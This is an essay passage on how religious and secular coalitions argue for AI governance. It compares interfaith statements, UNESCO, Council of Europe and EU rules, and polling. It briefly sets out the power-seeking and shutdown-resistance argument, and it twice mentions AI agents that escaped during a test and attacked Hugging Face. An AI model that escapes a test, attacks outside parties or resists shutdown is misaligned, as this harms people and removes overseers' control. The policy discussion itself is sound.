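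In Nigeria the language changed over time. The Christian and Muslim bodies from Abuja formed a coalition, and by March 2026 its spokesman was warning that artificial general intelligence could pose catastrophic risks to human safety and agency, according to African Examiner's *Religious Coalition Group, Trains Southeast Journalists On Religion Reportage* (2026). He also appealed to human dignity. The coalition may have learned more about AI in those 16 months or adopted its foreign partner's vocabulary, and the newspaper reports aren't enough to tell which. Another of its complaints is certainly local. Evans Onyemara, general secretary of the Christian Council of Nigeria, told journalists, including one from Premium Times, that people were using AI to turn young Nigerians against religion, and he linked this to a return to traditional worship in the southeast. He was worried that part of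 African religious identity was coming back, while a speaker in Nairobi had feared that AI would wipe it out.

The All Africa Conference of Churches also adapts its language to its audience. In Nairobi it spoke of ubuntu. In Berlin it joined German and international church agencies at a symposium on digital rights and accountability, which its article *Faith Leaders Call for Ethical Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes. In October 2026 it sent representatives to another Nairobi roundtable, organized by an interfaith alliance and a London technology firm. Christian Daily International's *African faith leaders discuss AI safety and ethics at Nairobi roundtable* reports discussions of children, extremist recruitment and African languages. All these subjects matter to African churches, but others helped choose them each time.

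## Stating the case to secular audiences

Legislators, judges, trade unions and human rights groups usually have to give reasons that don't depend on any faith, even when many of their members are religious. Their moral vocabularies differ. A public health official asks how much harm a rule would prevent, a defense lawyer asks whether the accused got a hearing, and a union organizer asks who gave the company so much power. Humanists, who look for a good life without God, have their own declaration on AI. An advocate can derive the sample policy from any of these four perspectives, though a critic would attack each derivation at a different step.

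### Preventing harm

The argument from harm rests on only one premise, that people shouldn't suffer or die when others could easily prevent it. For harms that AI already causes, this premise readily supports testing to find dangers, incident reports to stop companies from repeating mistakes, and liability to make carelessness expensive.

For catastrophes, the argument is based on expected loss. If a system had one chance in a thousand of killing all eight billion people, the expected loss would be eight million lives, and governments regulate far smaller dangers. The title of *Big bang, low bar* sums up the principle that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before officials should take it seriously.

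A critic would attack the one-in-a-thousand figure, because nobody has observed the event and the number has to come from an argument. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps. Engineers struggle to specify exactly what they want, as King Midas did when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach after a shutdown, so a capable system would tend to gather resources and resist being turned off. If it also became much cleverer than people, they could not regain control. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes recent versions of this argument and concludes that concern about extinction needs stronger support, given how much policy now rests on it. That paper came out in June, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging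 Face. The attack is good evidence that AI systems can pursue things nobody asked for, but much weaker evidence that one would try to seize power permanently.

Multiplying a tiny invented probability by eight billion can also justify almost any policy, including faster development, since AI might prevent the next plague. Advocates do better to explain the basis for their estimate and ask for measures that would be worth having even if it were ten times too high. The first three clauses of the sample policy pass that test. The fourth has some support from Steven Pinker, who dismisses most talk of AI doom but wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent, tamperproof computer is "don't build one." Swoboda and colleagues think that choice is more reliable than planning to switch the machine off later, because a superintelligence could manipulate the people responsible for doing so.

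### Rights and due process

An argument from rights starts with what others owe one person, whatever the total harms and benefits. The woman denied housing support by the software has a right to contest the decision. Under paragraph 38 of UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which member states adopted in November 2021, people should have access to the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and be able to put their case to a designated member of staff who can review and correct it.

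The clause on naming who is accountable for harm follows almost directly. Testing and incident reports follow because the woman needs the evidence they produce. She can hardly show that the software is faulty if only the company knows how often it has failed.

The weak step is the assumption that every serious harm violates a particular person's rights. According to *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), rights-based governance concentrates on individual harms and misses how AI systems reorganize decision-making at scale. The agency could give every claimant a perfect appeal and still lose the caseworkers who used to notice when a rule was making families homeless. The problem is worst for the fourth clause. A catastrophe would violate everyone's right to life, but it hasn't happened, and courts usually look for a real and immediate risk before ordering a government to act. A human rights lawyer who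 supports the red line will probably have to base the argument on harm rather than rights.

### Democratic control over private power

People who hold power over others should have to answer to them. The makers of the most capable AI decide what hundreds of millions of people can ask a machine to do, and what risks everyone else runs. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a paper on AI policy in Africa, cites research showing that the most advanced AI development is concentrating in a few institutions whose influence increasingly resembles that of states. On this view, the first three clauses are ordinary oversight, like what legislatures already exercise over banks. The fourth has a different justification, which is that voters who allow a system nobody can control make a decision that no later voters can undo, much as if they had voted to abolish elections.

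AI companies can affect people and organizations without their consent. The woman at the welfare agency never chose the software, and Hugging Face never chose to take part in OpenAI's test. A company's defenders would deny that its power resembles a government's, since customers can leave and nobody goes to prison for refusing a chatbot, but that argument only addresses customers' complaints.

A harder objection to appeals to democracy is that voters may choose speed. Americans elected a president who calls the alarm about AI a hoax. The European Parliament went the other way in November 2026, voting 405 to 133 for a nonbinding resolution that seeks closer scrutiny of AI and an international agreement modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. The vote shows that elected politicians can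 hold this position and win. Advocates who appeal to democracy have to accept the result when a vote goes against their policy, and try again.

### Humanism and the Luxembourg Declaration

Humanists International, a worldwide federation of nonreligious groups, adopted the *Luxembourg Declaration on artificial intelligence and human values* (2025) at its general assembly on July 6, 2025. Humanists UK's *Humanists pass global declaration on artificial intelligence and human values* (2025) explains that the British group drafted it with advice from AI experts and other member organizations. It has ten principles, and these bear most closely on the sample policy:

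- Human judgment and responsibility come first, and decisions that deeply affect people's lives "must always remain in human hands."
- No corporation, nation or special interest should hold unaccountable power through technology.
- Citizens should have the means to query and contest how others use AI.
- Governments and business leaders must commit to long-term safety research and monitoring.
- They must also give priority to environmental harms and "long-term risks to human survival."

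The declaration therefore supports the third clause well and the fourth in spirit. It doesn't mention outside testers or incident reports, and it contains no ban on uncontrollable systems. It is unusual in treating discrimination and human survival as parts of one program.

A critic would question whether human responsibility requires human decisions. Humanists base their ethics on reason and evidence. If good evidence showed that software made fewer mistakes than caseworkers about housing claims, humanists would seem to have reason to favor the software, but the first principle would still require a person to decide. A humanist can answer that claimants are owed not only accuracy but also someone who can explain the decision and reverse it. Rabbi Nevins made much the same distinction about self-driving cars.

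A humanist version of the sample policy might read:

> People make AI and must answer for it. Those who build the most powerful systems should let outsiders test them, report serious failures and say who will pay for any harm. They should not build systems that no one can control, because future generations could not correct our mistakes.

### The policy in official texts

UNESCO's recommendation, the Council of Europe's convention and the EU's AI Act mix these vocabularies, but they differ widely in force. States apply the UNESCO text voluntarily. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened its convention for signature as a binding treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, but only the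 EU has ratified it. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains that the treaty needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. The Hungarian outlet cites the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the treaty "expressive hard law" because governments gain a reputation by signing while its mechanisms go unused.

| Clause of the sample policy | UNESCO, 2021 | Council of Europe, 2024 | EU AI Act, late 2026 |
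|---|---|---|---|
| Admit outside testers | Partly: audits and impact assessments | Partly: testing before first use "where appropriate", with no mention of outsiders | Partly: independent experts advise the EU's AI Office on the risks of the largest models |
| Report serious incidents | Not among its principles, though it protects whistleblowers | Partly: states must see that harms are documented | Yes, for models that pose systemic risks |
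| Name who answers for harm | Yes: always a person or an existing legal entity | Yes in principle, with remedies for violations of human rights | Partly: fines for companies, but no compensation for victims |
| Do not build what nobody can control | Only limits on uses, such as social scoring, and human control over life and death | Only a duty to consider banning certain uses | Bans on some uses. Loss of control is a risk to manage |

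The convention's exemptions matter as much as its principles. The convention doesn't cover national defense, and states need not apply it to AI that protects their national security. It also leaves out research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, so lawyers could dispute whether the convention would have applied. Each state also chooses how to deal with private companies. Norway will apply the convention's principles to them directly, and the EU will do so through the AI Act.

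The AI Act is the only one of the three with real enforcement behind it, and the EU has just postponed part of it through an amending regulation that Cooley, a law firm, dates to July 24, 2026. According to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*, stand-alone "high-risk" systems, which include software for deciding claims to public benefits, now have until December 2, 2027 to comply, and AI built into regulated products has until August 2, 2028. If the woman with the housing claim lived in Europe, she would have to wait another year for the protections that matter most to her. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendment also banned some further uses and gave the AI Office more power to enforce the rules.

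### Whether extinction talk crowds out present harms

In 2023 the journal *Nature* urged readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Benjamin Jensen makes the same complaint about Washington in CSIS's *The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI*. He thinks money and hearings go to a hypothetical rogue machine while software already decides who gets credit, work and medical care. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) describes extinction stories as an ideological distraction that leads people to accept present harms to avert a future one. Critics in poorer countries also ask whose survival counts. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* quotes an accusation that wealthy countries are "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering."

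Jensen presents Pope Leo as an ally, which is only partly accurate. The encyclical does focus on power and human dignity, but Leo also asks for a slower pace, and the Vatican's 2025 note says existential risk deserves serious attention.

A fair test found little support for the claim that talk of extinction distracts the public from AI's present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI catastrophe, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but concern about bias, misinformation and lost jobs stayed higher than concern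 about catastrophe throughout. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as critics would predict, but the larger third experiment didn't reproduce this result.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that reading five headlines in one sitting is limited exposure, and that participants' opinions don't show how a government will spend its money. It leaves open whether extinction talk affects funding and regulators' attention. Swoboda and colleagues look at politics and find the claim that such talk distracts from present harms largely unsupported. Their best example is California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed the one about catastrophic risk. Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which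 has a stake in the answer, but anyone can check the veto.

The critics have a better case in Europe, where the EU delayed its high-risk rules while its oversight of the largest models went ahead. But the stated reason was that technical standards weren't ready, which is hard to trace to fear of extinction. The critics may also be right about companies. *Whose Safety?* (2026) argues that calculations about catastrophe have shaped the safety frameworks that leading developers publish. A firm can follow its own framework faithfully and still have little to tell a claimant whom its software wrongly refused. The Future of Life Institute received more than $600 million in 2024, according to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, but nobody knows whether that money would otherwise have gone to work on bias. A real test would compare grants, hearings and regulators' staff time over several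 years.

### Whether both sides need the same institutions

Defenders of extinction talk often reply that both groups want inspectors with access, honest reporting and companies that answer to the law. They are largely right about the companies that make AI. The EU's AI Office monitors the largest models for systemic risks, including loss of human control and violations of fundamental rights, according to Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live*. An inspector who enters a laboratory to look for deception can look for bias on the same visit. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) goes further and argues that present harms can make a catastrophe more likely. For instance, a public that can no longer tell true reports from fakes would respond badly to a warning.

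The argument works much less well for organizations that use AI. In the EU, national authorities supervise most ordinary applications, so a complaint about a welfare agency's software goes to a different office from a report about a dangerous model. The office handling the welfare complaint needs experts in benefits law rather than in rogue agents. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* finds a similar split. Domestic regulators can deal with near-term problems such as deepfakes, while the concentration of power requires international coordination and a say in global rules. An African government with a small budget has to choose whether to build its domestic or international capacity first.

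Researchers on the two sides also use the same words to mean different things. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) treats AI safety and AI ethics as separate fields that share terms such as "alignment" but differ in motivation and scope. Swoboda and colleagues concede that priorities can also conflict, since someone worried about bias may want cleaner training data, which someone worried about extinction may consider useless.

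The "same institutions" reply holds for the sample policy's testing and incident reports. It fails for the red line, which does little for a claimant, and for everything the policy leaves out, such as duties on the agency. A coalition that wants support from both sides should add a clause for the claimant and refuse to give it up in negotiations with legislators.

### The charge that AI safety is a religion

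Some critics question AI safety's foundations as well as its priorities. In 2023 the *Washington Post* quoted people who said that claims about AI catastrophe "sound closer to a religion than research." The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres developed this criticism in 2024. According to *Whose Safety?*, they argue that AI safety grew out of seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism (the hope of improving human beings through technology), effective altruism (an attempt to do the most good with limited resources) and longtermism (the view that the far future matters enormously). They connect these movements to eugenics and argue that the movements, like Christianity, divide the future into utopia and apocalypse.

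The two stories do resemble each other, since in both a power far greater than humanity arrives and people are either saved or destroyed. *Building God, Fearing Doom* (Woodward, 2026) describes people in Silicon Valley who hope that AI will overcome death and others who expect it to end civilization. The comparison is most damaging on ethics, because anyone who believes that trillions of future lives are at stake can excuse nearly any harm to people alive now. Critics are right to watch for that reasoning.

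A forecast of AI catastrophe can resemble a religious apocalypse and still be true. Nuclear war would also be an apocalypse, and physicists can calculate what a warhead does. Claims about loss of control are at least partly testable, because testers can look for systems that deceive their overseers or resist correction, and can report that they found none. A listener who suspects that an advocate's view rests on faith can ask what evidence would lower the advocate's estimate of the risk. Several years of more capable systems passing such tests would be a sensible answer, and the suspicion is justified if the advocate has no answer.

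The charge of quasi-religious belief also applies to people who want faster AI development. According to *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), belief in technology's superiority sometimes becomes a quasi-religious faith, and effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI as fast as possible, turns it into a moral duty. Peter Thiel's lectures on the Antichrist are openly religious. Religious listeners may dislike this argument because it uses "religion" to mean a belief without evidence. Advocates who seek help from religious leaders should not answer critics by treating religion as an insult.

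### Religious wording before a secular audience

Secular listeners can object to religious wording even when they agree with the policy. A case for AI testing that opens with "God gave people the care of the world" starts from a premise an atheist legislator rejects. It may also remind her of churches that lobby on abortion. Words such as "apocalypse" and "prophet" reinforce claims she has read that AI safety is a faith. Secular campaigners use such language too, as when Elon Musk warned in 2014 that developers of AI were "summoning the demon."

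Humanists UK gave a polite example of the reaction in June 2026. In *UK Government urged to adopt humanist AI principles* (2026), the group welcomed Pope Leo's concerns about human dignity and the common good, then pointed the government to the humanists' own declaration. The humanists agreed with much of what he wanted but preferred to base it on their own principles. Message testing would be needed to find out how many listeners feel the same way.

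An advocate usually needs to make only small changes for a secular audience. The Catholic version of the sample policy warns against handing the care of the world to "something we cannot call back," and a secular version can keep the quoted phrase and drop the rest. "Playing God" can become "taking a risk with other people's lives without asking them." A pastor who testifies to a city council can give his religious reason for coming in one sentence, as his own, and spend the rest of his time on the woman whose caseworker couldn't tell her the reason for the software's decision against her.

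## Writing one statement for many traditions

A coalition of Baptists, Muslims, Buddhists and humanists can't give one shared reason for wanting AI rules, because its members' reasons contradict each other. The usual solution is to write down the demands and leave out the reasons. A pastor speaking for himself at a city council meeting can give his own reason in one sentence.

### Agreement without shared reasons

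Jacques Maritain, who recommended this method for the 1948 human rights declaration, told a story about a UNESCO meeting in France where someone was astonished that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. The participants answered that they agreed as long as nobody asked them why. The UN General Assembly then passed the declaration by 48 votes to none, but eight countries abstained. Saudi Arabia, one of the eight, objected to the right to change one's religion and to the article on marriage. Those were disagreements about the list itself, so leaving out the reasons couldn't remove them.

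The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called such results "incompletely theorized agreements" in a 1995 article. He observed that judges often agree on who should win a case without agreeing on a theory of justice. He thought this showed respect for the losers, who don't have to hear that their deepest convictions are wrong. People also do the reverse, agreeing on an abstraction such as equality but not on what it requires. "AI must remain under human control" is an agreement of this kind. A clause on incident reports is an agreement on a specific result, which is much more useful to a legislator.

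In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls described an "overlapping consensus", in which people of different faiths and philosophies support the same political principles, each for their own moral reasons. He contrasted it with a truce, which lasts only while the balance of power makes it convenient. An AI company that backs a slowdown because it is ahead has joined a truce, while a diocese that wants people to be responsible for what machines do would presumably still want that if it ran an AI company itself. At the G20 Interfaith Forum in Salt Lake City in October 2026, the Orthodox metropolitan Emmanuel of Chalcedon offered an image close to Rawls's idea when he pointed to the choir behind him, whose sopranos and basses sing one song on different notes, according to Church News' *President Oaks welcomes world religious leaders to G20 Interfaith Forum* (2026).

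Rawls also held that people who decide basic questions of justice owe others reasons they could reasonably accept, which he called public reason. In 1997 he relaxed this rule to let people bring in religious reasons at any time, provided that they also gave proper public reasons in due course. The duty falls mainly on judges, legislators and candidates for office, and churches may argue among themselves however they like. A joint statement can therefore open with God under Rawls's rule, and coalitions that leave God out usually do so to get more signatures.

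In *Religion in the Public Sphere* (2006), Jürgen Habermas argued that believers may use religious language in public debate, but that lawmakers and judges must rely on reasons in a language everyone can follow. Someone therefore has to translate religious arguments, and he thought secular citizens should help. His favorite example was the belief that humans are made in the image of God, which became the equal dignity of all human beings. He also admitted that translation can lose something, as when sin became mere guilt.

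### Whether translation costs believers more

The philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff objected in 1997 that these rules burden religious people unfairly. Many believers think they ought to base their decisions about justice on their faith, not just add faith to a case made on other grounds. If they must give secular reasons, they have to compromise what they see as a religious duty, while secular citizens can speak in public much as they think in private.

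Rawls could answer that he asks the same of everyone, since a strict utilitarian can't base a law on utilitarianism either. That is true, but the demand is easier for the utilitarian to meet, because public language in most Western countries is already close to utilitarian language. Habermas's answer is better because he shares out the work of translation. Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier went further in 2009 and argued that citizens don't need shared reasons, as long as each has a good reason of their own to accept the law. On their view, a Baptist can support outside testing because of sin and a humanist because of evidence, and neither has to translate anything. But people who don't know each other's reasons can't predict how their partners will read a clause when something unexpected happens.

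The objection seems strong against a joint statement that requires believers to give up their reasons, but weak against one that leaves those reasons out while each community publishes its own. Some difficulty remains. Jewish and Christian leaders who met in Rome in October 2025 wrote that "we must refuse to idolize or worship AI", a line with no real secular equivalent. The line would also trouble many Hindus, who have heard Christian missionaries call Hindu worship idolatry. In a coalition of many faiths, the burden of translation falls on whoever didn't write the first draft, often another religious community.

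### Five texts, clause by clause

Even participants confuse the statements named after Rome. The National Association of Evangelicals reported that its president, Walter Kim, had gone to Rome in October 2025 to endorse the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life launched in 2020 with Microsoft and IBM among the signatories. Kim actually signed the Rome Summit on AI Ethics' *Joint Statement on AI Ethics* (2025), the Christian and Jewish statement that Christian Daily quoted. He later listed its five principles as accuracy, transparency, privacy, security and the common good of human dignity. The American Security Foundation organized both the summit and the statement, according to the Ethics and Public Policy Center's *EPPC President Ryan T. Anderson and Fellow Carter Snead Sign Groundbreaking AI* (2025). The Rome Declaration of July 2026 is a third document,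 about both AI and nuclear weapons.

The table compares five recent texts with the sample policy.

| Text | Outside testing | Incident reports | Who answers for harm | AI nobody can control | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraternity appeal to Pope Leo, September 2025 | Yes, before release and throughout a system's life | No | Developers, vendors, companies, deployers, users, institutes and governments | Legal ban. No superintelligence without scientific consensus and public consent | Governments, under a binding treaty with an enforcement body |
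| Christian and Jewish statement, October 2025 | Yes, but without saying who tests | Not among its five principles | People keep moral responsibility | No superintelligence until "we agree" that it is safe, controllable and wanted | Companies, governments and people of faith |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | No | No | No | Prohibition until scientists broadly agree and the public strongly supports it | Nobody named |
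| Rome Declaration, July 2026 | Yes, internal and external evaluations | No | Developers, for keeping to principles they publish | No fully automated self-improvement without the means to monitor and halt it | Governments, developers and nuclear states |
| G20 Interfaith Forum draft, 2026 | Companies must verify safety for young people | No | The providers who develop and deploy AI | Only a ban on autonomous weapons | G20 governments |

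The September appeal, *Fraternity in the age of AI*, came from a working group that Paolo Benanti, a priest who advises the Vatican on AI, assembled during a Vatican event on fraternity. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures*, the group included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and the institute's president, Max Tegmark. The appeal asks for more binding rules than any of the other four, and it is the only one to demand a general treaty on AI. Its liability clause is weaker than it looks, because a company can try to shift blame to six other parties if users and governments are liable along with developers and vendors.

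The October leaders' red line is close to the one in the Future of Life Institute's statement, released on October 22, 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Kim and Johnnie Moore, the evangelical who had organized the letter to President Trump, signed both statements. But the "we" in the leaders' "we agree" could mean almost anybody, whereas the institute asks for a scientific consensus. When leaders reaffirmed the joint statement in Athens in May 2026, the National Association of Evangelicals' *Athens Summit Moves AI Ethics From Principles to Action* listed the five principles and left out the red line. An advocate who cites the Rome statement against superintelligence should quote the exact sentence and ask the signatory whether it still stands.

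The Rome Declaration, in full the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), is not strictly an interfaith text. About 200 laureates, AI experts, former heads of state and Catholic prelates adopted it, according to Catholic Culture's *Nobel laureates, Catholic prelates adopt Rome Declaration* (2026). It ends with a plea from Bertrand Russell, an atheist, and Albert Einstein to "remember your humanity, and forget the rest". A cardinal can accept that plea only if "the rest" doesn't include God. The declaration's clause on self-improvement is probably the best red line of the five, because it specifies the prohibited act, the safeguard that would make it permissible, and the organizations and governments that must refrain from it. The liability clause is poor because it would hold developers accountable for following principles they wrote themselves, so a company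 with undemanding principles would owe very little.

The G20 Interfaith Forum, which brings religious views to the meetings of the largest economies, produced its first formal AI policy paper in 2026. Richardson (2026) wrote the paper, *AI Innovation and Human Dignity*, with John Havens of an engineers' ethics initiative and William Jones, who runs the Future of Life Institute's religion program. They hoped to encourage dialogue with the Trump administration, which may explain why their recommendations don't mention superintelligence. Two months earlier, the forum's own association had endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which would prohibit superintelligence. Wadsworth (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Dignity*, reports that participants who discussed the draft at Georgetown University also wanted it to go further, with rigorous testing before gradual release and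 enforceable limits on AI.

None of the five groups demanded incident reports. The Pro-Human signatories came closest, with a clause that people should be able to find out why a system caused harm and who is responsible. Investigators can't find that out if nobody knows the harm happened. A coalition that wants to add something new could start by demanding incident reports.

### The sample policy at three levels of detail

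At the most general level, the sample policy becomes a principle:

> People must answer for what AI does, and AI must stay under human control.

The US bishops, the Doha jurists, the Southern Baptists and the humanists could all sign this statement, but so could Jensen Huang and every AI company, without having to change anything. It can open a meeting or serve as a preamble.

The next version names who must do what:

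> Governments should require the makers of the most capable AI to let independent testers examine their systems, to report serious failures and near misses to a public authority, and to name who will pay for harm. Governments should also forbid anyone from building AI that no one can control.

A Catholic bishop could sign this statement, as long as nobody claimed that Church teaching requires these particular measures. A mufti could sign for himself, and Rabbi Gil Student, who regards AI policy as outside his expertise, could sign as a citizen. Joseph Hutchinson, the Baptist pastor who doesn't want America to slow down, might accept the first sentence and refuse the second, so the coalition should let people endorse the two separately. A Christian who shares Peter Thiel's fear of world government would find none proposed here. Huang would probably drop out, which is a good sign that the statement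 now commits its signers to something.

A third version, with invented numbers, is nearly a bill:

> Before releasing a model above a size set by law, or using it internally, a developer must give testers full access to it for 60 days. A public agency chooses the testers, and a levy on developers funds their work. Developers must report serious failures and near misses within 72 hours, and must carry insurance that pays injured people first and settles with other firms afterwards. If a developer cannot show that it can shut a model down, the agency may stop that model's training. This law does not override stricter state laws on children.

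Unions, campaign groups and denominations with lobbyists could sign this. The last sentence might even win over the National Association of Evangelicals, which would have hesitated to sign the second version for fear of losing state protections. More detail therefore doesn't always reduce the number of signers. But a congregation has no way to judge whether 60 days is better than 30, and clergy who sign lend moral authority to a technical guess that may be wrong.

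The Pro-Human signatories show how far a broad coalition can go. Their declaration has 33 clauses, including calls for an off-switch for powerful systems and criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm. Steve Bannon endorsed it, as did Progressive Democrats of America, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO labor federation, several Christian leaders and at least two Jewish ones. Most of its clauses are about as specific as the second version above, with no numbers or deadlines. One signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, added a note that the provisions on liability and competition would need more work. Written reservations like this are common in treaties, and religious coalitions could sensibly use them more. A workable package might therefore combine the second version as the common text, a page from each community giving its own reasons, and the third version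 as an annex for people qualified to judge it.

### How drafts go wrong

Some commitments are too vague for anyone to break. One of the six principles in the Rome Call for AI Ethics' *The Call* is "AI must be reliable." Every AI system makes mistakes, so either every company that signed has broken its promise or none has. The Rome Declaration calls for a treaty against the "reckless" integration of AI into nuclear command, but no government will describe its own integration as reckless. Commitments that name no responsible party have the same fault. A Vatican meeting on children and AI in November 2025 resolved to "unite voices across generations and beliefs" (Fondazione Child and Child Dignity Alliance, *The Dignity of Children and Adolescents in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), and nobody can noticeably fail to do that. Drafters can test a clause by trying to describe how a company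 could sign it and then break it. If they can't, the clause needs rewriting.

At a meeting in Baltimore, Katherine Marshall, the forum's vice president, similarly pressed Muslim organizations to say exactly what governments should do. She remarked that moral assertion alone rarely persuades (Wadsworth, 2026, *Muslim Voices on AI, Human Dignity, and the G20 USA Agenda*).

Hidden disagreement tends to show when signatories explain a text in their own words. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) collects comments on the Statement on Superintelligence. Bengio wants to find out how to "safely advance toward superintelligence." Moore calls building it immoral and "completely unnecessary." Russell says the text is not a ban in the usual sense, while Tegmark says experts want to ban it. They can all sign today, but if scientists one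 day agree that superintelligence is safe and the public approves, Bengio's reason for the prohibition will be gone while Moore's will remain, and the statement's terms will support Bengio's position.

There may be another hidden disagreement about personhood. David Zvi Kalman argued in 2024 that people should consider granting some personhood to machines that present themselves as people. He has since endorsed the Pro-Human declaration and contributed to the G20 draft, both of which rule out legal personhood for AI. He may have changed his mind, or he may have meant something other than legal personhood in 2024. His partners should know which before a legislator asks. They should also check whether signatories agree on the Fraternity group's rule that AI must "never" make life-or-death decisions, because Rabbi Nevins thinks that using self-driving cars could become a duty if they save lives.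 Drafters can find these differences by asking every signatory about the same difficult case in advance and writing down the answers.

Concepts from one tradition can also be mistaken for universal ones. The Georgetown participants called the values behind biblical limits on prices and debts "broadly shared human ones", and some of them are. But the discussion began from the image of God and a common ancestor for all people, and participants urged the forum to reach well beyond the Abrahamic faiths. The Rome Call has had this problem for longer. Eleven world religions joined it in Hiroshima in 2024, by the count in the Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024). The Vatican academy and the Italian government had already drafted the text with technology companies, according to Christian Today's *In Hiroshima, the Vatican joined religious leaders to change the narrative*, so the religions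 that joined in Hiroshima had not shaped its principles.

The G20 drafters tried harder and covered eleven perspectives. Wadsworth, in *AI Innovation and Human Dignity*, finds that some concerns recur across traditions "that agree on little else", led by war, the environment and unequal access, then the young, then privacy and belief. Loss of control isn't among them. The survey behind that finding is uneven. Its account of Hindu concerns covers only the declaration of an intergovernmental summit that India hosted. Its Shinto section relies on Audrey Tang, a Taiwanese official, and appeals to "dependent origination", a Buddhist doctrine. The paper credits no Hindu or Shinto contributor. The Catholic and Latter-day Saint sections grew between the Richardson draft, which circulated first, and a later one, but the Muslim section stayed the same, even though the forum had held the Baltimore meeting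 so that Muslims could help shape its agenda.

Several sets of ethical guidelines for AI exist, but there is still no uniform one. *Marrying Wisdom to Action* (2026), from the interfaith network Religions for Peace, suggests that the main reason may be that concerns about AI vary with local values and traditions. Rabbi David Rosen, a co-president of the network, says it has "not been particularly good" at turning its wisdom into political action. The network has chosen to focus on AI in weapons, where religious leaders already agree on a good deal. The forum wants a broader text, so it should at least ask a Hindu scholar and a Shinto priest to write the paragraphs on Hinduism and Shinto.

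## Testing whether a message changes minds

When a bishop signs a joint statement, legislators want to know how many Catholics in the diocese agree with it, which a survey can measure. Its writers may want to know whether the religious wording persuaded anyone. That requires an experiment, in which researchers randomly assign people different messages and compare their answers afterward. Campaigners often cite surveys as if they were experiments, and there are few of either on religion and AI policy.

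### What religious people already think

Most Americans already want limits on AI before they hear any message about it. In an October 2026 poll reported in AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. About 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. A message can't do much to raise support for an idea that is already so widely accepted, but it has more room to raise support for a particular policy clause or to make people care enough to act.

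Pollsters seldom report what religious people think about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) breaks down the answers of 1,320 American adults by party, age and use of AI, but not by faith. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, had 14,239 people in seven countries choose between hypothetical plans for regulating AI. Plans that put safety first beat plans that put innovation first by 12 percentage points, and left-right ideology didn't affect people's choices. Religion wasn't among the characteristics they compared.

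The most relevant exception is *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 about AI that could feel pleasure and pain or see the world from its own point of view. The more religious members of the public were more likely to favor regulating such AI immediately and to favor banning it, while the more religious researchers were more likely to want governments to encourage it.

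These results are weaker than they sound. The comparisons by religiosity were exploratory, and Dreksler and colleagues don't discuss them in the main paper. Each person saw only seven of the fourteen policy statements, so about 360 members of the public answered the question about a ban. Of those, 31 percent supported a ban and 41 percent opposed it, so even a clear effect of religion might leave most believers undecided or opposed. The survey also doesn't show whether respondents were worried about people or about the machines. A believer might want the ban because they think only God should create souls, but that reason doesn't apply to the sample policy's red line, which covers systems nobody can control, whether or not they feel anything.

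In September 2025, Lifeway Research surveyed 1,200 American Protestant churchgoers and found that 61 percent were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, including 67 percent of those with evangelical beliefs and 55 percent of the rest (Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 Churchgoers Concerned About AI’s Impact on Christianity, Study Finds*). But two months later, the Barna Group found that 44 percent of practicing Christians often used AI in their personal lives, compared with 31 percent of all American adults (Christianity Daily's *44% of Practicing Christians Use AI*). An advocate who assumes that worried churchgoers avoid AI will probably be wrong about many of them.

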